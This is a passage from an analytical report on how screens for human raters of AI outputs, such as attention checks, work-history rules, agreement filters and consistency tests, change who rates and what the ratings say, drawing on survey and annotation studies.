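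Two later surveys give enough detail to calculate adverse impact ratios. The first covered 2,725 California adults in 2014. *Three Essays on Survey Methods and Their Applications to Measuring Political Behavior* (Li, 2022) reprints the analysis, which Li wrote with R. Michael Alvarez and two other political scientists. One check required people to type "government" in a box below a question about political activities. The other two were rows in a grid of opinions, with instructions to select "I'm indifferent" or "Disagree strongly". The survey dropped people as soon as they failed a check, as a rater screen might, and 36% failed one of the three.

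The second survey was Rettig and Blom's own, with 4,026 people from a German panel that recruits at random from the general population, whereas most research on attention checks uses volunteers. One page showed a question about how people would vote in a referendum on leaving the European Union. The text included an instruction to click the survey's logo instead of answering, and 61% did.

| Survey | Groups compared | Pass rates | Ratio |
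|---|---|---|---|
| California | Aged 18–24 and over 65 | 46.8% and 79.5% | 0.59 |
| California | No high-school diploma and postgraduate | 53.8% and 69.8% | 0.77 |
| California | Women and men | 64.1% and 64.5% | 0.99 |
| Germany | Under 29 and aged 49–58 | 54.0% and 63.9% | 0.85 |
| Germany | Low and high education | 51.9% and 65.5% | 0.79 |
| Germany | Men and women | 56.8% and 65.1% | 0.87 |

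The German pass rates are approximate, because Rettig and Blom published each group's share of the people who passed, not its pass rate.

Education made a similar difference in both places. The 95% confidence interval for the German ratio runs from about 0.73 to 0.86, so the true figure could be above or below four-fifths. The age gap was much larger in California, where the pass rate rose steadily from the youngest group to the oldest. In Germany, only the youngest group differed clearly from the rest. Women did better than men in Germany but not in California.

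California's age gap also shows how small disparities multiply across several checks. Among people who reached each check, the ratio between the youngest and oldest groups' pass rates was 0.92 on the first, 0.77 on the second and 0.84 on the third. The product of these is the overall ratio of 0.59.

The German check changed the sample's make-up only slightly. The share of people under 29 fell from 13.3% to 11.8%, and the share of people with low education fell from 15.5% to 13.2%, while the share of women rose from 48.2% to 51.6%. If a rater pool shifted by the same amounts, the preference data would probably change little unless these groups' preferences were very different from other raters'.

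Smartphone users also passed more often than people on computers or tablets (about 66% versus 59%), the opposite of what researchers often fear. These results don't suggest that phone users are careless, though requiring raters to use a computer could still be sensible for long texts.

Rettig and Blom also varied the length of the text. The pass rate was 79% with 58 words and 41% with 347 words. They found no consistent sign that longer texts lowered pass rates more for some groups than for others. The ratio of the pass rate among people with low education to that among people with high education was 0.81 for the shortest text, 0.92 for the second longest and 0.63 for the longest, so it didn't fall steadily with length.

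Neither survey's results cover race. Some evidence on race comes from mock-vignette checks, in which people read a short passage about a fairly dull policy issue and then answer factual questions about it. In American samples, age and race are the only demographic traits consistently linked to performance, and both links are modest. Party, ideology and interest in politics are not consistently linked to it. This is mildly reassuring for developers who worry that attention checks will tilt a rater pool to the left or right.

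### Do people who fail give worse answers?

Young people's lower pass rates would be less troubling if the people who failed weren't reading. Researchers have repeated several published experiments in which people read one of two versions of a text and then gave an opinion. The version they read affected opinions more among people who had done well on a mock-vignette check than among people who had done badly. That is what we would expect if many of those who did badly hadn't read the text.

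The California survey had people compare policy options two at a time, which is close to what raters do. Some gave circular answers, preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. Among people who expressed a preference in every pair, 38% of those who failed an attention check were circular, compared with 25% of those who passed. People who failed therefore gave worse data on average, but most of them still gave consistent preferences.

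After the November 2018 election, Li and Alvarez surveyed voters and checked official records to see whether each person had voted and by what method. People who failed attention checks misreported more often, although many answered accurately. Dropping them improved the estimate of how many people voted by mail, but not the estimate of turnout. Attentive people were more likely to have voted, so the remaining sample contained too many voters.

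Rater screens could have the same problem. People who skim instructions may also prefer shorter answers. If so, an attention check would, by excluding them, make long answers look more popular than they are among the public. It would skew ratings less on matters unrelated to attention, such as whether a reply is too formal.

### Time limits can hide a disparity

Many researchers remove people who answer too quickly. Rettig and Blom tried this on their own data, requiring at least 0.3 seconds per word, and compared the results with the logo check. About 56% of people with low education and 57% of people with high education met this minimum. The ratio of the two pass rates is 0.99, compared with 0.79 for the logo check, so the minimum time looks much fairer.

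The time limit would have rejected about 21% of the highly educated people who had read the instruction and clicked the logo, probably because they read fast, compared with about 13% of people with low education who had done the same. It would also have let through 23% of the less educated people who had missed the instruction, compared with 15% of the highly educated.

Raghavan and Kim warn that equal selection rates don't show whether the selections were correct. Here, a developer who looked only at the ratio would choose the time limit and lose a fifth of its careful, highly educated raters.

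### When careless people end up in the wrong group

Errors in the data can also make a small group's pass rate look low. Blatte and Schaffner studied a large American survey run by YouGov, a polling company that removes the least attentive people before it releases the data. Depending on the year, 4% to 6% of the remaining respondents supported both proposals in a given contradictory pair, such as having 10% more police on the street and having 10% fewer.

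These people were more common in minority groups that the survey identified with a single yes-or-no question, probably because someone who clicks "yes" to everything also clicks "yes" when asked whether they belong to a small group.

A few careless people who tick the wrong demographic box can distort a comparison of pass rates. Suppose 1,000 people take a screen, and the 900 careful ones pass while the 100 careless ones fail. Eighteen of the careful people belong to a small minority. If ten of the careless people tick the minority's box by accident, the minority appears to have 28 applicants and a pass rate of 64%, compared with 91% for everyone else. The ratio of the two rates is 0.71, even though every careful member of the minority passed.

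Inattentive respondents may give wrong demographic details, which may have inflated some published gaps between groups. Blatte and Schaffner cite a 2023 study in which young adults and Hispanic people were more likely to count as "bogus" respondents, a category that includes people who paid no attention. Some of these respondents may not have been young or Hispanic. A developer can reduce the problem by taking demographic details from a profile that applicants filled in on another day.

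### From survey respondents to raters

These results all come from surveys, and raters have more to lose than survey respondents. Robinson, Rosenzweig and colleagues (2019) argue in *Tapped out or barely tapped?* that most workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk make a good effort because they fear rejections. If young survey respondents fail because questions about politics bore them, young raters who need the money may do much better.

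Raters also see attention checks repeatedly and may learn to spot them. The checks would then partly test familiarity with such checks, which favours people who have done a lot of online work over equally careful newcomers.

Recruitment may sometimes affect who becomes a rater more than attention checks do. Attention checks tend to favour older people, yet most of the InstructGPT raters who answered OpenAI's survey were young, so the checks probably don't explain why that pool was young.

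### People with symptoms of ADHD, autism or OCD

Attention checks might be especially hard for people who struggle to concentrate on dull material. Siritzky, Cox and colleagues (2023) looked at this in *Standard experimental paradigm designs and data exclusion practices in cognitive psychology*, using a project in which participants were asked to fill in about 20 questionnaires in an hour. Participants also had to answer three simple multiple-choice checks about the questionnaire that came next. Those who answered wrongly got feedback and tried again. The researchers excluded anyone who needed four attempts at one check or at least seven across all three.

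Compared with the 919 people who met every requirement, the 33 who failed reported more symptoms of ADHD (an average score of 55 against 44), autism (22 against 19) and obsessive-compulsive disorder (25 against 17). They were also more anxious and impulsive, and less conscientious. If we picked one person at random from each group, the excluded person would have the higher ADHD score about 63% of the time.

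I think this evidence is weaker than it looks. The excluded people may not have been reading the questionnaires that produced their symptom scores. Most people report few symptoms, so someone who clicks at random will tend to score above average even without a condition. The scores also aren't diagnoses, and 33 people is a small group. Comparing pass rates between people with and without a diagnosis would be more convincing, particularly if researchers recorded the diagnosis beforehand.

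Even if we take the scores at face value, excluding these people hardly changed the sample's average ADHD score, which fell from about 44.5 among all 952 people to 44.1. But the checks were lenient, and a rater screen that allows only one attempt could exclude many more people with ADHD.

Whether that would be unfair depends partly on the job. A rater who has to read long answers for hours needs to concentrate. Someone who loses focus during a tedious sign-up form might still rate well in short sessions, and an attention check in that form would wrongly exclude them.

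### Language requirements

Researchers who need fluent raters often screen them by background instead of testing them. *Annotating Dimensions of Social Perception in Text* (2026), a dataset about how warm and competent people seem in written sentences, admitted only raters from nine mainly English-speaking countries. The list includes Barbados, Belize, and Antigua and Barbuda, so it is broader than Meta's in some respects, but it shares the flaw of excluding fluent speakers who live elsewhere.

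*VisJudge-Bench* (2025) collected ratings of the quality and appearance of charts. Raters had to be native English speakers, hold at least a bachelor's degree, and have between 100 and 10,000 approved projects with an approval rate of at least 97%. Because these rules exclude everyone without a degree and all non-native speakers, the adverse impact ratio for both groups is zero. Even a Dutch designer who has worked in English for 20 years would be excluded. The researchers wanted raters who would understand the terminology, but a short vocabulary test would have checked that directly.

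Some projects require raters to know two languages. *JuICE* (2026), which tests whether AI judges can spot cultural errors, required raters to be proficient in both English and the main language of their country, and to have spent at least half their lives there. Thirteen of the 14 raters from Bangladesh were men, and ten were under 25, while nine of the ten South Korean raters, recruited under the same rule, were women. The English requirement could favour young men in Bangladesh if they have had more access to English-language education, but the groups are small and there is no information about who applied, so the researchers' contacts could explain both results.

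For *Evaluating Cultural and Social Awareness of LLM Web Agents* (2024), researchers wanted native speakers with a deep understanding of each country's culture. In an unusual step, they also checked that every candidate's last name was common in that culture. This may have caught some people who lied about their background, but it could also exclude a Russian from a Tatar family, a woman who took a foreign husband's name, or an immigrant's child who had never lived anywhere else. The project's information about each country would then come mostly from its ethnic majority.

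Kunilovskaya and colleagues also used ethnicity as a proxy for language in their audit. Their instructions were to count raters as native speakers if a paper gave an ethnicity that matched the language of the task. The 24% of tasks counted as having language proficiency reported may therefore include some for which the paper reported only ethnicity.

An actual language test is fairer in principle than these rules, because a fluent speaker from any country can pass. But there seem to be no published figures on raters' pass rates by native language or dialect. A test scored on standard American grammar might fail a speaker of Nigerian English who understands every sentence and would judge better than most Americans how a reply sounds to users in Lagos.

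### Work history and Amazon's "Masters"

Work-history rules exclude far more people than most tests do. Robinson and colleagues, some of whom worked for a company that helps researchers recruit participants, analysed records of more than 250,000 Mechanical Turk workers. Researchers commonly require 100 completed tasks and a 95% approval rate. Close to 35% of the workers had completed fewer than 100 tasks. About 72% had completed fewer than 1,000, the minimum Meta's researchers set for rating Humpback. A minimum of 5,000 would exclude about 89%.

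The effect on who does the work is smaller because newcomers do little of it. The 72% of workers who had completed fewer than 1,000 tasks did only 12% of all tasks in the records, while the most active 5.7% did 42%. This may be partly because the rules kept newcomers out of most jobs.

We can't tell from these figures which demographic groups are excluded most often. More than half of the American workers active in any year were new to the platform, so a strict work-history rule mostly selects people who joined earlier and stayed. If newcomers differ from long-standing workers in age, race or education, the rule will slow demographic change in the pool.

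More experienced people also aren't clearly more careful. In the German panel, about 66% of new members passed the logo check, compared with 56% of those who had belonged for four to six years. These were survey panellists rather than raters, and they didn't risk having their work rejected. Still, the result gives developers reason to be cautious about assuming that people who have done a task many times still read the instructions.

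Amazon awards its "Master" qualification with an unpublished algorithm and charges clients an extra 5% to recruit only workers who have it. Rouse (2020), in *Reliability of MTurk Data From Masters and Workers*, compared Masters with other workers on a personality test and a cognitive ability test. The Masters' answers were no more reliable on either test and, if anything, were less reliable on the ability test.

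Trenge and Griffith (2024), in *Master Turkers*, gave about 300 workers two short questionnaires and calculated Cronbach's alpha, which measures how well a group's answers to related questions fit together. A value of 1 means they fit perfectly, and researchers usually want at least 0.7. On a questionnaire about positive feelings, alpha was 0.73 for Masters and 0.82 for other workers. On a self-esteem questionnaire, it was only 0.34 for Masters, compared with 0.76 for the others.

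Half of the self-esteem questions were worded in reverse, so a confident person should agree with one half and disagree with the other. The low score suggests that many Masters agreed with questions without noticing which way they were worded.

But Trenge and Griffith relied on workers to say whether they were Masters. About half claimed to be, and nearly half of those said they had been on the platform for less than a year. Careless workers who answer yes to everything would also claim to be Masters, so some of the unreliable "Masters" may not have been Masters. The survey paid 12 cents and took about four minutes on average, which gave workers little reason to read carefully.

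Rouse's results suggest that the Masters label adds little, though I wouldn't conclude that Masters are worse. Meta's researchers came to the same view when they dropped the requirement for their own raters. Meta's experience is probably more relevant to a developer, because Rouse used personality questionnaires, which are a different task from comparing AI answers.

Trenge and Griffith deliberately didn't ask about age, sex or race. They asked about first language, but only six people said theirs wasn't English (five of 155 self-described Masters and one of 151 other workers), too few for a useful comparison. So we can't tell from their survey whether Anthropic's early reliance on Masters changed the demographic mix of its raters.

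## Do agreement tests remove careless raters or dissenting ones?

Unlike attention checks and work-history rules, agreement filters score a rater's opinions directly, so they may remove honest dissenters as well as careless raters. Researchers have tested how well three common filters distinguish the two groups, and others have tried checking whether raters agree with themselves instead of with each other.

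### How three filters score a rater

The formula for Cohen's kappa corrects two raters' agreement for chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two raters each mark 10 of 100 replies as harmful, and four of those are the same replies. They agree on 88 replies, four that both call harmful and 84 that both call safe. If each had picked ten replies at random, they would have agreed on 82 on average. Kappa is the agreement above chance divided by the most that was possible, so here it is 6/18, or 0.33. Two raters who each call half the replies harmful and also agree on 88 get a kappa of 0.76, because they would agree on only 50 by chance. To use kappa as a filter, researchers average each rater's kappa with everyone else and remove the people with the lowest averages.

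As the example shows, kappa can be low just because one answer is much more common than the other. Hovy, Berg-Kirkpatrick and colleagues (2013), in *Learning Whom to Trust with MACE*, found this in a task about word meanings, where nearly everyone answered correctly but the correlation between a rater's average kappa and true accuracy was only 0.13. They also point out that removing the rater who agrees least always raises the average agreement, however good that rater's work was, so the method has no natural stopping point.

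Their alternative, MACE, works much like the cultural consensus model with a single answer key. A rater gives the true answer with probability θ, the competence, but otherwise follows some habit, such as usually clicking "safe", instead of guessing evenly:

P(right answer) = θ + (1 − θ) × P(the habit happens to give the right answer)

A rater with a competence of 0.6 who clicks "safe" 80% of the time when answering out of habit will correctly label 92% of the safe replies and 68% of the harmful ones. MACE estimates the competences, habits and true answers that would make the ratings most likely.

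It misjudges careful dissenters in the same way, because it assumes that anyone who tries will give the one true answer. Someone who reads closely but disagrees with the consensus on 30% of yes-or-no questions would get a competence score of about 0.4, since 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.7.

Hovy and colleagues acknowledged that the assumption was unrealistic, but it worked well on their three tasks, all of which had answers from experts. The correlation between estimated competence and true accuracy was at least 0.90. They used competence to weight each rater and didn't discard anyone. Other researchers later used competence as a cutoff.

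*CrowdTruth 2.0* (Dumitrache, Inel and colleagues, 2018) starts from the view that disagreement is worth preserving and often shows that a question is ambiguous. But its worker quality score multiplies a rater's average agreement with other individual raters by the rater's agreement with everyone else's combined answers.

Suppose seven of ten raters call a reply harmful and three call it safe. Each of the seven agrees with six of the other nine raters, so the first part of their score is 0.67. The second part is the cosine similarity between the rater's vote and the six-to-three split among the others, which is 6/√(6² + 3²), or 0.89. Multiplying the two gives a score of 0.60. Each of the three who said "safe" gets 0.22 and 0.27, for a score of 0.06.

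The full formula gives ambiguous questions less weight, so being in the minority on a question that divides everyone lowers a rater's score only slightly. But it also gives low-scoring raters less weight and repeats the calculation until the scores settle. If the same three people are in the minority on every question, their score for agreement with other individuals falls from 0.22 to 0.03 in the second round, because they agree only with each other and each of them now has less weight. Dumitrache and colleagues suggest that these scores can help identify "communities of thought". A developer who uses them only to remove low scorers will tend to remove the smaller community first.

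### Testing the filters on known spammers

Fleisig, Orlikowski and colleagues (2025), in *Balancing Quality and Variation*, tested all three filters on two datasets whose creators had kept the answers of people they considered spammers:

- In DICES-350, 123 people rated the same 350 items for harmful language on a three-point scale. The creators had marked 19 of them (15%) as spam.
- In a survey of Mechanical Turk workers, 207 people answered 16 questions about their experiences of the work on a seven-point scale. The creators had marked 40 of them (19%) as spam.

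The researchers ranked the raters with each filter, removed more and more of the lowest-ranked ones, and checked how accurately the filter separated spammers from genuine raters. They compared this with removing raters at random and with removing nobody.

Removing nobody is hard to beat on accuracy, because treating everyone as genuine is correct for 85% of the DICES raters (104 of 123) and 81% of the survey respondents. Each spammer removed adds one correct decision and each genuine rater removed adds one mistake, so a filter improves accuracy only if more than half of the people it removes are spammers.

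On DICES, kappa and MACE were more accurate than removing nobody when they removed fewer than 10% of the raters, and they did best at about 2% to 4%. CrowdTruth quickly became less accurate than removing nobody. On the survey, no filter beat removing nobody at any cutoff, so at least half of the people removed were always genuine.

Even the best setting leaves most of the spammers in place. It removes four percent of the DICES raters, or about five people. If all five were spammers, 14 would remain.

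Fleisig and colleagues also measured how filtering changed the variety of opinion, using entropy, which describes how evenly ratings are spread over the possible answers. For two answers, entropy is 1 bit if people split 50–50, 0.47 bits if they split 90–10, and zero if everyone agrees. All three filters generally reduced entropy as they removed more people. CrowdTruth reduced it fastest, although its creators designed it to preserve disagreement. CrowdTruth also narrowed the overall spread of ratings (their standard deviation) in both datasets, while MACE and kappa did so only in the survey.

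Losing some variety is good if it comes from removing random clicks, so a more revealing measure is how far each item's average rating moved from the average among genuine raters. In the survey, this error changed little while the filters removed fewer than 5% of people, and then grew. In DICES, it grew much faster with CrowdTruth than with the other filters. Once they removed more than about 5% of people, all the filters moved the average label away from the genuine raters' average. The results were less clear for the full distribution of ratings, whose distance from the genuine raters' distribution eventually rose in the survey but fluctuated in DICES.

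The filters would probably do worse as qualification tests than these results suggest. Each DICES rater had given 350 answers, far more than any screening test described so far would collect. The survey collected 16 answers per person, which is closer to a normal test, and the filters did worse on it. But its length may not be the reason, because the survey asked people about their own working lives, and honest answers to such questions should differ.

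The study also covers only two datasets. The team considered 22, but most of the others had no record of which raters were spammers, or their owners no longer had the rejected answers. In a few, the creators had removed only one person. When developers delete the work of failed raters, no one can check later whether the filter was right.

The spam labels are debatable. Some researchers define spammers as people who click at random, others as people who repeat a pattern to finish quickly, and careful people sometimes fail attention checks for innocent reasons. The labels in both datasets are based on a mix of attention checks, records of how people worked, and the answers themselves. If some honest dissenters were labeled as spammers because their answers looked odd, the filters would seem more accurate than they are.

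### Why a spammer can look agreeable

Suppose most raters call 80 of 100 replies safe and 20 harmful. A careless rater who clicks "safe" every time without reading matches the majority on 80 replies. A careful dissenter with a stricter standard calls 50 replies harmful, including the majority's 20, and so matches on only 70, which means that a test of simple agreement ranks the careless rater higher.

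MACE can distinguish the clicker from the dissenter. The clicker never identifies a harmful reply, so the best explanation is a competence of zero and a habit of clicking "safe". The dissenter identifies all 20 harmful replies and 50 of the 80 safe ones, which fits a competence of about 0.63. But if the majority had called all 100 replies safe, the clicker would have matched it and MACE would have rated the clicker as fully competent.

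Fleisig and colleagues found both patterns when they tested the filters on artificial spammers. All three filters clearly beat removing nobody when the spammers answered at random. When the spammers always gave the dataset's most common answer, MACE was perfect on DICES, but the other two filters failed. All three failed on the survey, where one answer was the most common for most questions.

Kappa's failure on DICES is odd because someone who always gives the same answer agrees with other people exactly as often as chance predicts. Their kappa should therefore be zero, which is lower than most careful raters would get. A possible explanation is that kappa is undefined for two people who both always click "safe", since the formula becomes zero divided by zero, and the result may depend on how the software handled those pairs. Kappa did about as well as MACE with the real DICES spammers.

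Most of the real spammers gave answers that were hard to tell apart from anyone else's. The few who stood out tended to give nearly the same answer every time, which made their answers less random than those of genuine raters. A filter that works best against random clicking is therefore poorly suited to catching the spammers who are easiest to recognize.

In *NUTMEG*, Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens (2025) simulated 150 raters labeling 500 items, with 80% of the raters in a majority group and 20% in a minority. The two groups held different views on some items, and some raters occasionally answered at random. As the share of divisive items grew, MACE and four other standard methods continued to recover the majority's views but became worse at recovering the minority's. MACE also estimated raters' competence less accurately. Its estimates had an average correlation of 0.58 with true competence, compared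 with 0.81 for NUTMEG, a version of MACE that allows each group its own true answer.

The simulated groups were more uniform than real ones, since every attentive rater in a group gave the same answer. NUTMEG also needs enough raters from each group. With 45 minority raters out of 150 and five ratings per item, it recovered 92% of the minority's views. With 15 minority raters, it would have needed more than 15 ratings per item to do as well. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2026) takes a related approach that doesn't require demographic labels. It clusters raters by how much they agree with one another and then models each cluster's perspective.

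### Raters who disagree with themselves

A developer could avoid penalizing raters for minority views by checking whether each rater's own answers are stable. Ghafouri and colleagues examined this kind of stability in two existing datasets. In PRISM, people scored AI replies from 1 to 100. In *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), 100 people rated how harmful 150 prompts were, from 0 to 100.

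Some people in PRISM happened to score the same reply to the same prompt more than once. The researchers looked at 44 cases in which the two scores differed by at least 15 points, and the average difference was 35. One person scored a chatbot's polite answer to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions.

The researchers judged that in 25 of the 44 cases the person probably had no real preference. In another 14, the person seemed to have formed a preference on the spot. For example, someone scored a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model at 87 and later at 54, perhaps because it seemed balanced the first time and evasive the second. Four cases looked like confusion about the task, and one like a real but unsettled opinion. These are the researchers' interpretations, and because they selected cases with large differences, the figures don't show how common each problem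 is among all ratings.

PluriHarms had no repeated prompts, so it compared prompts with similar meanings. On three pairs it treated as equivalent, 17% of the responses differed by more than 30 points. One person gave 100 to a request for steps to override a nuclear reactor's boron controls while ignoring alarms, and 0 to a request for a plan to raise the reactor's power by changing boron levels while suppressing automatic shutdown. Everyone in the data had passed attention checks, so inattention is probably not the whole explanation. The average score also fell from 80 to 65 between the two wordings. Some people may have read "maximize reactor power output" as an engineering goal, and so judged a slightly different request.

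### What the inconsistency ratio measures

Ghafouri and colleagues calculated an inconsistency ratio for each PluriHarms rater to see how unstable raters affect the final labels. They sorted the prompts into themes, such as child harm or privacy, and measured how much a person's scores varied within each theme. They then divided this by the variation expected in a random set of the same person's scores. A ratio of 1 means that the person's scores vary as much within a theme as across unrelated prompts.

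Li, Mire and colleagues deliberately wrote the prompts within each theme to range from harmless to clearly harmful, so the ratio does not measure whether raters repeat their answers to the same prompt. Suppose one rater scores five prompts about children at 90, 95, 85, 90 and 90, and another scores them at 10, 40, 60, 80 and 95. The second rater will usually look more inconsistent, but may be better at telling a parent's innocent question from a dangerous one. I would therefore be cautious about treating a high ratio as a sign of poor work.

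Stricter raters tended to have lower ratios, with a correlation of −0.65 between the ratio and a rater's average harm score. Raters in the more consistent half gave harm scores 13.2 points higher on average than those in the less consistent half, a large gap of roughly one standard deviation of the differences between individual raters. Part of this may be a side effect of the scale, since a strict rater who scores most prompts in a dangerous theme near 100 has little room to vary.

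The 13-point figure is the difference between the two halves, so a developer who kept only the more consistent half would raise the average by about half as much, or 6.6 points.

The researchers then repeatedly drew five raters for each prompt and took a majority vote on whether the prompt scored above 50. The earlier figure of 18.6% flipped verdicts comes from the paper's main text. In the appendix, 17 of the 150 prompts flipped when they used only the more consistent half, and 11 flipped when they used only the less consistent half. The first count is 11.3% of the prompts, and only the two counts together come close to 18.6%, so the filter probably flipped closer to 11% of verdicts.

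An effect of this size still matters, but developers should expect a smaller one for two reasons. The filter removed half of the raters, far more than the 2% to 4% that worked best for Fleisig and colleagues. PluriHarms also contains many borderline prompts by design, and a small shift in opinion flips those most easily. Removing a random half of the raters for comparison would help show how many of the flips were due to chance.

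Neither team trained a reward model on the filtered ratings. Ghafouri and colleagues call it an open question whether filtering by consistency would improve a reward model.

### Did inconsistency depend on who the raters were?

Ghafouri and colleagues found little evidence that raters' backgrounds or psychological traits predict how inconsistent they are. They tried to predict the inconsistency ratio of 97 PluriHarms raters from race, sex, sexual orientation, age, education, income, politics, religion, online habits and psychological traits. No trait had a statistically significant effect at the 5% level, and together the traits explained little or none of the variation between raters. The results for PRISM were similar. Inconsistency appeared to depend more on the subject matter than on the rater's traits.

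This finding suggests that a filter can change the labels considerably while leaving the demographic mix of the pool almost unchanged. That is plausible because people within any group disagree a great deal. In PluriHarms, demographic and psychological traits on their own explained only about 2% of the variation in harm scores.

However, the appendix doesn't rule out a demographic skew. The researchers conclude that no predictors are moderate or large, but they report no power analysis, which would show how large an effect their sample could reliably detect. The largest estimated difference among the demographic groups was for women, whose ratios were 0.044 higher than other raters' (standard error 0.024, 95% confidence interval from about zero to 0.09).

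The estimated difference of 0.044 is nearly half the standard deviation of raters' average ratios, which is about 0.1. Assuming that the estimate is right, that the groups are equal in size and that the ratios follow a bell curve, a filter that keeps the more consistent half would pass about 41% of the women and 59% of the other raters. The adverse impact ratio would be about 0.7, below the four-fifths threshold. However, the true difference may well be zero. For Black raters, the estimate was 0.031 and the interval runs from −0.05 to 0.11, so the data are compatible with no gap or with a substantial one in either direction.

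Fleisig and colleagues showed that agreement filters removed genuine raters, but they didn't report whether the filters removed some demographic groups more than others. That depends partly on whether the groups give different ratings.

### Agreeing with others and agreeing with yourself

An agreement filter compares a rater with other people, while a true test of self-consistency asks the same person the same question twice. The two tests catch different people:

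| Type of rater | Agreement with others | Agreement with own earlier answers |
|---|---|---|
| Careful, with common views | High | High |
| Careful, with unusual but settled views | Low | High |
| Careful, but undecided | Middling | Low |
| Clicks at random | Low | Low |
| Always gives the most common answer | Often high | Perfect |

A self-consistency test is fairer to dissenting raters, but someone who clicks "safe" every time passes easily. It also fails people who are undecided, who may be the majority on questions of taste. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend at least 15 to 20 repeated items per rater. If a developer used 20 and required at least 15 matching answers, someone tossing a coin would have a 2% chance of passing. Someone who repeated their own preferences 68% of the time, like the participants in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, would have a 34% chance.

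Researchers can also look for contradictions within a single session. In *The Authenticity Gap in Human Evaluation*, Ethayarajh and Jurafsky (2022) asked 60 people to compare sets of AI-made images. Each person estimated the chance that set A was better than set B and, separately, the chance that B was better than A. The two estimates should add up to about 100%, so the researchers excluded anyone whose total exceeded 110% on any of four comparisons. After this and basic exclusions for language and repeat submissions, 29 people remained.

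The remaining 29 raters more strongly preferred the images that should have been better, which suggests the filter removed some confused or careless people. It may also have favoured people with firm opinions. A torn rater who answers 60% and 55% fails, while a confident one who answers 95% and 5% passes.

For an earlier experiment on AI-written stories, Ethayarajh and Jurafsky told raters that they would reject work if the answers were "unusually different from other survey respondents". A rater who needs the money might respond by guessing what most people would say. The ratings would then agree more closely, and a filter applied afterwards would remove fewer dissenters because some would already have hidden their views.

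## Do demographic and cultural groups rate AI outputs differently?

How far the loss of part of a group shifts the average rating depends on how differently its members rate:

change in the average = change in the group's share × difference between the groups

The earlier test cut group B from 33% of the applicants to 25% of the raters. If 60% of B and 50% of A prefer a certain answer, support for it falls only slightly, from 53.3% among applicants to 52.5% among raters. If 90% of B and 30% of A prefer it, support falls from 50% to 45%, and the reward model would start to score the other answer higher.

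### Preferences between AI answers

Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026), in *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, had 23,404 people in the United States and Britain talk to two unnamed chatbots at once and choose the better one. They then ranked 28 models separately for each demographic group. A model's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places on average, compared with 1.5 within a political group and 1.3 within an ethnic group.

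A model from the French company Mistral ranked first among Americans aged 18 to 34 but fifth among those aged 55 and over. In Britain, it ranked second and tenth among the same age groups. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro ranked first overall, so a pool of only young Americans would have picked a different winner. A mostly young pool is realistic, since most of the InstructGPT raters who answered OpenAI's survey were young.

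However, ranks can make small differences look large. Many of the lower-ranked models were statistically indistinguishable, so a slight shift in taste could move a model several places. All three researchers also work for Prolific, which sells access to demographically balanced samples and so benefits if demographics matter.

Nationality seems to matter less than one might expect for everyday requests. For *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Meta researchers surveyed 3,000 people in each of five countries: the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each sample matched its country's population on traits such as age and education. Each person saw 20 requests, such as one for help with public speaking, and chose among four answers to each. Three expressed different values, and the fourth was the default answer from Meta's Llama 3.3 model.

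Most of the answers varied along one of two scales that the political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel derived from the World Values Survey. One scale runs from traditional values, such as religion and deference to authority, to secular ones. The other runs from emphasizing economic and physical security to emphasizing self-expression.

People's scores were distributed similarly in all five countries. Most people were near the middle, but every country had many people towards each end of both scales. In the World Values Survey, by contrast, the same scales explain much of the variation between countries. The researchers suggest that this is because the survey asks about topics such as God and abortion.

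These scores leave out every case in which someone chose the default answer, and the countries did differ in how often that happened. Americans chose it 61% of the time, Italians 53%, the French 51%, Brazilians 45% and Indians 35%. If a developer's applicants were half American and half Indian, a rule that excluded everyone in India would raise the default answer's share from 48% to 61%.

The reason may be translation rather than values. Translators worked from English originals, and half of the Indian participants read the answers in Hindi, so some may have disliked the wording. Even so, the result suggests that a country list like the one Meta used for Humpback, which left out India and Brazil, could noticeably change ratings of ordinary answers.

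An older dataset, PRISM, is less useful for comparing groups, although 1,500 people contributed to it. They wrote their own prompts, and only one person judged each set of answers, so two groups' ratings might differ because they asked about different things rather than because they have different preferences.

### Safety and offensiveness

Google researchers built DICES to study disagreement about safety. People tried to provoke a chatbot into unsafe replies, and raters then judged the conversations (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023, *DICES Dataset*). All the raters for DICES-350, which Fleisig and colleagues used to test agreement filters, were in the United States. For the larger DICES-990, 173 raters in the United States and India judged 990 conversations, with 60 to 70 raters per conversation.

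Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues (2023), in *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety*, analysed both sets. In one conversation, a user suggested looking for "the lynching tree" and the chatbot cheerfully agreed. Of the 23 Black raters, 70% called this unsafe, compared with 36% of the 25 White raters. Women and men differed much less, with 61% of women and 55% of men calling it unsafe. The researchers picked this conversation to illustrate disagreement, so most of the others probably divided the groups less.

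Across the whole dataset, race and gender interacted strongly, particularly among South Asian and East Asian women. Indigenous and South Asian raters were especially sensitive to how harmful a conversation was, although only ten raters were Indigenous. Comparing all men with all women could miss differences like these, as could checking a screen's pass rates one trait at a time.

DICES-350 is also a rare dataset that shows which raters were removed. The researchers removed 19 people for poor work, 14 of the 61 men and five of the 62 women. They removed six of the 29 Black raters and none of the 22 Latino raters. Women's share of the pool rose from 50% to 55%. If women are six points more likely than men to rate a conversation "unsafe", as they were for the lynching conversation, this change raises the overall share of "unsafe" ratings by less than 0.3 points.

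Google's safety experts labelled the same 350 conversations and disagreed with the raters' majority on 34% of them. In most of these cases, the experts chose "unsafe" and the majority chose "safe". A rater who always sided with the majority would therefore match the experts on only 66% of the conversations, and would fail a screen that required 75% agreement with the experts' labels.

*When Do Annotator Demographics Matter?* introduced POPQUORN, a set of 45,000 judgments from 1,484 people whose sex, age and race matched the US population. For one task, 262 of them scored the offensiveness of Reddit comments from 1 to 5. Black raters' scores were 0.29 points higher than White raters' on average, after adjusting for other traits. People aged 60 to 64 scored comments 0.31 points higher than the youngest adults did. Scores didn't differ significantly by sex or level of education.

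These gaps are less certain than the significance tests suggest. The analysis accounted for differences between comments but not for each rater's scoring habits. Each person scored about 50 comments, so a few unusually strict raters could make a whole group look strict.

### Separate pools for African American and LGBTQ raters

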